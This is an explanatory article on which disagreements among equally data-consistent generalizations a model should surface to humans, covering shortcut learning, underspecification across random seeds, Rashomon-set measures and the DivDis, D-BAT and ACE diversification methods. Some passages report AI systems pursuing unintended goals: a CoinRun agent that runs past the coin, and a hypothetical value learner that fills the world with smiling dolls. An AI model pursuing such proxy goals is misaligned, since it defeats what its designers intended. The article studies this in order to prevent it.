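# Which disagreements among equally consistent generalizations a model should surface to humans

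## What is the problem, and where did it come from?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead of written instructions. A finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule, and those rules can give opposite answers on cases the examples don't cover. The system can guess which rule its makers meant, or it can ask a person. It could ask a practically endless number of questions, so it needs a way to decide which ones deserve a person's attention. AI safety researchers have treated this as a distinct problem since about 2014.

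*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the usual illustration, a story about tanks. Someone wants a program that can tell whether a photograph of woods has a tank concealed among the trees. They photograph the empty woods on one day and the woods with tanks on the next. The program learns to separate the two sets, and it does very well on photographs held back from training. But it does badly on new photographs, because the first day was sunny and the second cloudy, and the program had learned to measure brightness.

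This is a parable, and it almost certainly never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected versions going back decades and found that they contradict each other on nearly every detail, including who did the research, when, and how the mistake was discovered. Soares puts the tanks under cloud, for example, while the 1992 article he cites, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, puts them in sunshine. Branwen's best guess is that the story began at a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested after a talk on tank recognition that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Branwen also thinks a modern image classifier would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way, partly because engineers now routinely vary the brightness of training images. He would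 rather people used real examples.

When the Dreyfus brothers told the tank story, they also made a point that retellings tend to leave out. If a network produces an unexpected association, one can say that it failed to generalize, or equally well that it was using a different definition all along and the difference has only now shown up. On that second view, the tank program made no mistake about the photographs, because it followed a rule that fitted them perfectly, even though it was the wrong rule.

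### Readings, shortcuts and underspecification

The photographs are the program's training data, and the tags "tank" and "no tank" are their labels. A reading is a rule that fits the training data. Researchers also call it a hypothesis, generalization or concept. "Contains a tank" and "is a dim picture" are two readings of Soares's photographs. They give the same answer on every photograph in the set but different answers on a photograph of a tank in sunshine. A disagreement is a case like this, where two readings of the same data give different outputs.

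A shortcut is a rule that succeeds in training by using a feature the designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network went by position. New pictures with the same layout could not reveal this, because all three rules classify them correctly. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's performance fell to random guessing. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, though most people would say shape was the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues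 concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

Underspecification is the general name for cases where the data or instructions fit several readings equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a whole training procedure, which is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-back data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, both 3 and 7 and 5 and 5 satisfy *x* + *y* = 10, so any method that returns a single pair must choose it on some basis other than the equation.

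A tie between equally consistent generalizations differs from another failure that looks much the same from outside. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs came to rely on the ink. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries extra information and the best-scoring predictor has to use it. The data therefore favour the unwanted rule over the intended one. A system that compares only the best-fitting rules can surface a tie to humans, but in the ink case it would discard the intended rule before it could ask about it.

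Source data are the labelled examples a model trains on, and target data are the cases it is later used on, which usually have no labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier whose source data show cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could label all the source data correctly by using either the animal or the background. The label of a single picture of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between the two.

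Target data also help to cut down the number of readings, which is otherwise unmanageable. Lee and colleagues begin with every function whose expected error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. They then count two such functions *f* and *g* as the same whenever

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every case *x* in the target data.

If no cow ever turns up in a desert and no camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule always give the same answer, so they count as one and the model has nothing to ask. Treating such rules as one is a sensible first filter, but it is coarse because it keeps every difference that does come up, however little anyone cares about it.

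### From wind patterns to "only when necessary"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, first framed this as a safety problem while studying how a system far more intelligent than its makers could learn what they value. One proposal was to train the system on labelled outcomes, much as an image classifier is trained on labelled images. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a hypothetical training set that labels many happy humans as good and many needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good. A system that followed this rule might build large numbers of cheap animatronic dolls.

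Hardly anybody would think to include a smiling doll in the training set and label it worthless, because the point seems too obvious to need saying. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted the system to find such gaps itself. They posed "ambiguity identification" as an open technical problem: given a set of training data and a model of the world, find the dimensions that the data neglect. They suggested that a useful question might resemble the earlier examples but differ from them along the neglected dimension, as a photograph of a tank in sunshine does.

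Soares pointed out the following year that a system could do this and still be useless. He imagined one that receives its labelled examples, then spends a week asking its operators about wind patterns and a second week asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy human-shaped things need to have brains.

All of those questions are legitimate by the 2014 standard. If the happy people in the training set all stood on low ground in calm weather, the data leave open whether happiness counts on a windy mountain. The system has correctly found a neglected dimension, and there will be thousands more like it. Humans find it obvious that brains matter more here than wind, but that judgement comes from outside the training set. Soares offered only leads: studying how people learn concepts from a handful of examples, finding a compact criterion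 that picks out the important ambiguities, or having the system consult a model of its operators.

The problem got its current name in 2016, when *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research topics. (They credit the name to Soares and Fallenstein.) In their version of the parable, a network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, but every Soviet tank in its examples stands in sunshine. They wanted a classifier that could recognize that it had seen no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask the user for help. It should identify such ambiguities automatically while "querying the user only when necessary". MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, gives another example. A classifier that has seen only house cats and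 dogs may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, so it should report that an image of one is ambiguous.

The meaning of "necessary" matters a great deal here, but the 2016 paper does not define it. Taylor and colleagues review the methods then available, including learners that abstain whenever their plausible hypotheses disagree. As they describe them, these methods detect that hypotheses differ but not whether anyone would care about the difference. The guarantee they hoped for, a system that makes "zero significant mistakes" after some period, has the same gap, because counting significant mistakes requires already knowing which mistakes are significant.

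They also acknowledged that it is hard to find the rival readings at all. A classifier that tracks its own uncertainty could handle the tanks if it had a variable for how much light levels matter to the label, because it would then be unsure about exactly the photographs it should be unsure about. They write that getting the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

So the task has three steps. A system has to find the rival readings, then filter out trivial differences, meaning those that change no outcome anyone cares about. It then has to surface the rest by bringing them to a person as a question, an example to label or a stated assumption. The method of Lee and colleagues finds readings and chooses among them with a few labels, but relies on the choice of target data for most of the filtering in between. Soares's imaginary system fails at the filtering. Its readings are real rivals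 and its operators could answer every question, but the differences in wind and elevation haven't been filtered out.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Unlike the tank story, this example from medical imaging is real. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" therefore show a drain that is already in place, and a model can do well on a collection of them by detecting the tube.

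*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that did something close to this. The model came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were very often ones without a drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test images and found one in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. A model that looked only for drains would have scored 0.5 at best on the second group, so this one had evidently learned some of each rule. It did worse on the more dangerous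 cases, since a collapsed lung that has been treated with a drain is usually benign and an untreated one can kill.

The problem persisted after that model. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) showed that performance fell on two collections when images with drains were left out. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of model, trained on images together with medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But their automatic drain labels were unreliable. When they looked closely at five images without a collapsed lung, they found drains that the labels had missed in three. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses drains as its test case, with training sets built so that 75% of the images with a collapsed lung also show a drain.

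In real collections like these, the drain usually, but not always, accompanies the label, so using it as extra evidence improves a model's predictions, much like the ink on the skin lesions. In a simpler case, suppose that a hospital's labelled images contain only patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain and patients with neither. Call "collapsed lung" reading L and "drain present" reading D. Both readings fit the source data perfectly, but the target data, next year's patients, include all four combinations of lung and drain.

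| Image | Answer under L | Answer under D | In the source data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | yes | yes | yes |
| No collapse, no drain | no | no | yes |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | yes | no | no |
| No collapse, drain | no | yes | no |

L and D agree on the first two rows and disagree on the last two. The third row is the dangerous one because it contains patients who haven't been treated yet, and relying on a model that follows D means sending them home. The same model raises a false alarm on the fourth row, for instance when a drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded.

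The source data leave the answers for the last two rows open, so strictly speaking 2 × 2 = 4 readings fit: L, D, "collapsed lung and drain", and "collapsed lung or drain". If a radiologist labels one image from the third row as a collapsed lung, that rules out D and the "and" reading, but a label from the fourth row is needed to separate L from the "or" reading. The two compound readings are less natural guesses, and comparing L with D is enough to show the difficulty.

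The system could also ask about the few images that are so blurred that nobody can make out the edge of the lung. One version of L counts them as collapsed and another does not. These images occur in the target data, so comparing the two versions' outputs there will not filter out the disagreement. But if the hospital repeats every blurred scan anyway, the disagreement is nearly trivial. The first label then hardly affects what happens to the patient, though a "yes" might move someone up the queue for the second scan. A system that picks questions by how unsure it is of each image could easily start with these blurred ones.

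## How different can models be that fit the same data?

L and D were easy to compare because someone had already thought of both. A system that has only its training data must come up with the rival readings itself. The easiest way to try is to train the same model several times and look for differences. A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed sets both. If two copies differ only in their seed and score equally well, but behave differently on new cases, the data did not determine that behaviour.

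### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example without a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. A program that fits the curve returns one pair or another depending on where its search starts.

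Nobody can write down the competing solutions of a large network, so the team looked for them by retraining the model with the same data and procedure but different random seeds. After checking that the copies scored about the same on held-back data, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show what rule a model has learned. In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

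The example from hospital records is more worrying. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three designs of the network's internal units, and all 15 scored within about two points of one another. Hospital records reflect staff routines as well as patients' physiology, such as the hour at which staff usually draw blood. When the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two copies that differed only in their seed each reversed many decisions, but mostly about different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a model trained without any timestamps did just as well on ordinary data, so the others didn't need to rely on timestamps to score well. By contrast, every copy should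 show the same fault with the ink on the skin lesions.

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even wider spread in language, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, meaning they trained each copy further to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But a model can do well on this task either by following the grammar or by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The two rules give different answers on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies were mainly matching words, and even the best followed the grammar only some of the time.

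The copies also seem to fall into two fairly distinct groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers grouped the same 100 copies by their final weights and got nearly the same division as grouping them by their use of grammar. The two groups' weights lay in separate low-error regions. So retraining can sometimes produce two distinct, competing generalizations.

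Much of the measured difference between models trained on the same data can be noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times on a language task. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation for its error rate on all data of that kind was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular sentences in the test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in overall accuracy.

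If we retrain a model many times and keep the copy that does best on one stress test, that copy may still do badly on others. D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another. A copy's good result can also depend on which test set was used. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an image leave the model's answer unchanged. Across copies trained with different random seeds, the correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for a collection of Mars images.

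### Counting the conflicts

Statisticians have a name for the collection of models that do about equally well. Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 of the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give discordant accounts of the same events, and researchers now speak of the Rashomon set. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun define it for classifiers that answer yes or no. Take a baseline model *h*₀, the one that somebody plans to use, and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model *h* of the chosen type for which

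error(*h*) ≤ error(*h*₀) + ε,

where the error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. They then measure how much the models in the set conflict:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different answer from *h*₀ under at least one model in the set.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if a single model from the set replaced *h*₀.

Suppose a bank has records of ten past borrowers and three models that predict who will repay. Model A is the baseline, ε is zero, and the three models are the whole set.

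| Borrower | Repaid? | A | B | C | Who disagrees with A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | C |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | C |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | C |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | nobody |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | nobody |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | B and C |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | B |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | nobody |
| 9 | no | no | no | no | nobody |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | nobody |

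Each model gets two borrowers wrong, so all three have an error of 20%. B or C gives a different answer from A for borrowers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the ambiguity is 5/10 = 50%. Replacing A with B changes two answers and replacing it with C changes four, so the discrepancy is 4/10 = 40%. If the bank had never found model C, it would have calculated 20% for both ambiguity and discrepancy.

The discrepancy can't go higher than 40% here. When the answer is yes or no, two models can only differ about a person if one of them is wrong, so the conflicts can't outnumber the two models' errors added together. This gives the bound that Marx and colleagues prove:

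discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(*h*₀) + ε.

L and D both fit the hospital's labelled images perfectly, so their error is zero, and with ε at zero the bound makes their discrepancy zero too. Marx and colleagues count conflicts on the training data, where readings that fit perfectly never conflict. L and D do conflict on the target data, so one has to count conflicts there to detect this kind of tie.

The measured conflict also depends on how one searches for the models, and even a large pool of fitted models can miss most of it. Marx and colleagues worked with records from a US system that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. They first fitted 1,100 linear models, which add up weighted features, by varying the settings that keep the weights small. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They then used a solver to find, for each person, the most accurate linear model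 that reverses that person's prediction, and checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the best model's. This exact search gave an ambiguity of 44%, and a similar one gave a discrepancy of 17%.

Such an exact search is generally out of reach for neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the models that a given training procedure reaches. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models gave estimates of ambiguity, or how many people get arbitrary answers, close to those from about two million decision trees, provided the small sets varied the training data as well as the models' parameters. But a small set that estimates ambiguity well could still miss a rare reading that changes only a few answers.

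### Why training settles on one rule

When several rules fit the same data, training with different seeds often produces only some of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to separate the labels, so training can stop at any feature that does this, and the network's design affects which one. Their star-and-moon network could classify shapes by position because it was fully connected. A convolutional network could not have done this, because it looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

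When several features fit the training data, networks often rely on the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked pairs of small images so that one class always had a handwritten zero above a car and the other a handwritten one above a truck. Four well-known kinds of network all learned to use only the digit, and randomly swapping the vehicles hardly changed their outputs. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go by.

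Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is worse evidence than the alternatives, so the digit being slightly better evidence may not explain why they relied on it. Shah and colleagues made artificial data in which a simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while several more complicated features could predict all of them. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. Small networks still used only the simple feature and got about 5% of new cases wrong.

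Networks can rely mainly on one cue even when others predict the label equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on images in which the colour, size, shape and orientation of a drawn object each predicted the label perfectly. It then tested them on objects that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. Three different kinds of network classified these objects mainly by colour, and the results varied little across ten random initializations. The smaller a network could be and still learn a cue by itself, the more the tested networks relied on that cue: colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000.

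Researchers built these datasets so that one feature is plainly simpler than another. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations depended on such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern systems. Scimeca and colleagues found a milder version of the bias on photographs of faces, where networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but on none of them exclusively.

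The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They report the same result across several seeds.

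Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were. But in both cases somebody had to realize that the coin's position should vary, and training ten more agents on the original levels would probably not have revealed that.

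### Larger language models

BERT is small by today's standards, and researchers have since repeated the exercise with models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total, with five existing runs, to ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the next-word probabilities of the largest Pythias in the collection and finds two seeds far from the rest, both from runs in which the training error spiked.

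Larger models seem to vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how much copies of a model trained with different random seeds differ over the course of training. The copies first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Copies also converged more reliably on common words and function words like "the" than on rare words and content words.

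This could mean that the problem shrinks as models grow, but the evidence is thin. The largest of the 50 PolyPythias runs has 410 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model of 2026. Close agreement on ordinary text, like an equal test score, also shows little about the unusual cases where generalizations differ. Fine-tuning can bring the differences back, too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two seeds of a fine-tuned model that both score 60% but give the same prediction on only 20% of the cases, the lowest overlap possible at that score.

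### What retraining misses

McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT varied widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, but not on passive sentences. For pairs like "the student was stopped by the doctor" and "the student stopped the doctor", nearly every copy wrongly predicted nearly every time that the first sentence implies the second. The best copy got 4% of such pairs right. Someone looking for disagreements among these copies would have found many, but would have had little reason to ask about passives.

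Sampling explains part of this. If each training run has a probability *p* of arriving at some reading, then *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 runs, that probability is 37% for a reading with a 1% chance per run and 99% for one with a chance of 1 in 10,000. So if 100 runs all miss a reading, that shows only that *p* is probably below about 3%.

Complicated readings may well be that rare. Scimeca and colleagues cite a bound on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function *f*:

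*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*·*K*(*f*) + *b*).

Here *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants with *a* above zero. As the function gets more complicated, the upper limit on its probability falls exponentially, and the number of runs needed to find it grows exponentially. The bound applies to random weights rather than trained ones, and nobody can calculate *K* exactly, so we can't use it to calculate how many runs are enough. But it is consistent with what Shah and colleagues found on their artificial datasets, where ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored every complicated feature.

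D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their method a conservative indicator and expect varying more than the seed to reveal a much larger set of models. Disagreement among retrained copies about something that matters is therefore good evidence that the data left it open, but agreement is only weak evidence that the data settled it.

Suppose the hospital retrains its chest X-ray model 100 times with different random seeds. A drain is a fairly distinct tube, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint, so every copy might rely on the drain. The copies would still differ in small ways, such as on scans where the tube is hard to see, and a system that surfaced their disagreements would ask about those scans. But all 100 would agree that an untreated patient with a collapsed lung is fine. To find a model that disagrees, the hospital would have to search for one deliberately,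 as Marx and colleagues did for one person at a time, instead of relying on random seeds to produce it.

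## Can a model be trained to hold several readings at once?

One way to search deliberately is to train several readings at once and penalize them for being too alike. The usual design has one large network that turns each image into a list of features, and several small output layers, called heads, that each turn the features into an answer. Every head has to fit the source data, while an extra term in the loss (the number that training reduces) pushes the heads to differ on the unlabelled target data. Three methods, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, differ mainly in this term.

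To compare them, take six of the hospital's patients from next year. One has a collapsed lung and a drain, two have a collapsed lung without a drain, one has a drain but no collapse, and two have neither. Reading L (collapsed lung) and reading D (drain present) give the same answer for three of these patients and different answers for the other three.

### Independent heads

DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is the method of Lee and colleagues. It trains the heads *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on together, and minimizes

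Σ fit(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ balance(*fᵢ*),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of heads and the two λs set how much each extra term counts. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the source data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

MI = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

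Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of target images on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*. If the answers are statistically independent, this share equals *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*) and MI is zero.

On the six images, L answers yes to one half and D to one third. If they are independent, both should answer yes to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the images, which is one image, and exactly one patient has both a collapsed lung and a drain. The other three combinations match too, so MI is zero and L and D are an ideal pair. Two heads that both follow D have an MI of 0.92 bits, because each answer determines the other. (A fair coin toss carries one bit.)

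Now suppose the second head outputs the opposite of D on every target image. The two heads disagree on all six, but the second still depends only on the drain, so someone who rejects D for ignoring the lung would reject the reversed head for the same reason. Each head's answer can still be predicted exactly from the other's, so MI is again 0.92 bits, and DivDis penalizes the reversed head as heavily as a copy of D. Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply rewarding disagreement.

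A head that answers no to every target image is also useless, but its answers are independent of any other head's. To prevent this, the balance term penalizes a head whose share of yes answers on the target data is far from an expected share, usually the share among the source labels. The expected share can be fairly rough. On a benchmark of bird photographs, setting it to 10% still gave nearly 80% accuracy on the hardest group of images.

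After training, the hospital has a model with two heads and doesn't know which one to use. DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' outputs differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On Shah and colleagues' stacked images of digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues found that one label chosen this way was enough to pick the head, while 32 labels were enough when they chose images at random.

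They also prove how many random labels are always enough. To pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, one needs

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best. If L is the intended reading and the target data have the same proportions as the six images, D is wrong half the time. Then Δ is 0.5, and 36 labels give 95% confidence. If L and D disagreed on only 5% of patients, the formula would give more than 3,500. Labelling only the images where the heads disagree avoids most of this cost.

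### Disagreement everywhere

D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training", rewards disagreement directly. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train an ordinary model on the source data and leave it fixed. They then train a second, separate network to fit the source data while disagreeing with the first on the target data. For each target image, the second network receives the penalty

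−log [*p*₁(yes) *p*₂(no) + *p*₁(no) *p*₂(yes)].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when they are certain to differ and grows without limit as they become certain to agree. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found the training unstable.

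Their argument for maximum disagreement is about the worst case. They assume the intended rule fits the source data, so the first model's error on the target data can't exceed its disagreement there with the source-fitting rule that differs from it most. If the second model comes close to that rule, the disagreement between the two models is roughly the largest error the first could have.

This works well if the target data contain only mixed cases, patients with either a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. If the first model follows D, then L is the rule that fits the source data and gives the opposite answer on every mixed case. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two yes-or-no features that always match in the source data.

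With all six images, however, the penalty also pushes the second model to answer no for the patient who has both a collapsed lung and a drain. The source data push the other way, because they contain images just like that one, labelled yes. But if the target images come from a new scanner and look slightly different, the second model could follow D on the old scanner's images and reverse it on the new one's, without learning anything about lungs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can add a shortcut in this way, when it is easier to tell source from target than to learn a new feature.

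D-BAT can fail even without a new scanner. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies a small problem with points on a plane, in which the first model follows a shortcut. When the shortcut and the intended rule agree on half of the unlabelled points, D-BAT's second model is the exact opposite of its first, so it gets the training labels wrong.

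### Disagreement where it already exists

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train the heads to disagree on only part of the target data. Two heads that start from different random weights will differ slightly by chance. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) finds the images where they already differ most and trains them to disagree more confidently there.

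The user first sets a bound, which is the smallest share of target images on which the two readings are likely to disagree. A training step then goes as follows:

1. For each target image, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each kind of disagreement: *p*₁(yes) × *p*₂(no) and *p*₁(no) × *p*₂(yes).
2. For each kind, select the *k* images with the highest chance, where *k* is the number of target images times half the bound, rounded down.
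3. Treat the disagreeing answers on the selected images as if they were correct labels, and adjust both heads towards them.

With two heads, the loss on the target data is

(1/*k*) Σ [−ln *p*₁(yes) − ln *p*₂(no)] + (1/*k*) Σ [−ln *p*₁(no) − ln *p*₂(yes)],

where each sum runs over the images selected for that kind of disagreement. The ordinary loss on the source data is added to this for both heads.

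Suppose that early in training the heads give the six images the probabilities below. Head 1 happens to rely slightly more on the lung, and head 2 on the drain.

| Image | What it shows | Head 1, chance of yes | Head 2, chance of yes | Head 1 yes, head 2 no | Head 1 no, head 2 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | collapse and drain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
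| 3 | collapse only | 0.6 | 0.3 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| 4 | drain only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | **0.56** |
| 5 | collapse only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the bound is 1/3, *k* is 6 × 1/6 = 1, so ACE selects one image for each kind of disagreement. It selects image 3, where the chance of disagreement is 0.42, and image 4, where it is 0.56. The loss is −ln 0.42 − ln 0.56 = 0.87 + 0.58 = 1.45. To reduce it, training raises head 1's probability of yes on image 3 and lowers head 2's, and does the reverse on image 4. If the two heads' probabilities become 0.7 and 0.2 on image 3, and 0.2 and 0.9 on image 4, the loss falls to 0.58 + 0.33 = 0.91.

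ACE did not select image 5, but the step probably affects it too. Image 5, like image 3, shows a collapsed lung without a drain, so if head 1 comes to rely more on the lung and head 2 more on the drain, their predictions for image 5 will also move apart. The target loss doesn't push the heads apart on images 1, 2 and 6, where L and D agree. D-BAT's penalty, however, would be largest on image 1, at −ln 0.18 = 1.71, although both heads classify it correctly.

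Too high a bound can make ACE select the wrong images. If it were 2/3, ACE would select two images for each kind of disagreement. Images 3 and 5 would suit the first kind. But only one of the six patients has a drain without a collapse, so ACE would select image 5 for the second kind as well and push both heads in two directions at once. To reduce this problem, Daniels and colleagues start with a bound of zero and raise it gradually during training. When one kind of disagreement is much more common than the other, they put both kinds in a single list and select from the top. With a bound of 1/2, that would select images 4, 3 and 5, the three mixed cases.

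### How often do the readings disagree?

The share of target cases on which the readings disagree is called the mix rate. It is 1/2 for the six images. Daniels and colleagues show that each method makes an assumption about it. They ask when the correct set of readings gets the lowest possible loss, so that training has no reason to move away from them:

| Method | Mix rate at which the correct readings get the lowest loss |
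|---|---|
| DivDis | the rate that independent readings would have, which is 0.5 if yes and no are equally common |
| D-BAT | 1 |
| ACE | any rate, as long as neither kind of disagreement is rarer than its share of the bound |

Suppose the hospital has 100 unlabelled images, L and D each answer yes to 50, and they disagree on only 10. Two statistically independent readings that each answered yes to half the images would be expected to disagree on 50. DivDis would therefore penalize L and D for agreeing too often and push the heads to disagree on some of the other 90 images, where the correct readings give the same answer. D-BAT would push them to disagree on all 90. ACE with a bound of 0.1 would not penalize the correct pair, because the 10 disagreements are evenly split, with L alone answering yes to five and D alone to the other five.

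Training can meet this condition without finding the right readings. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training meets it at every mix rate, because its loss doesn't use the target data.

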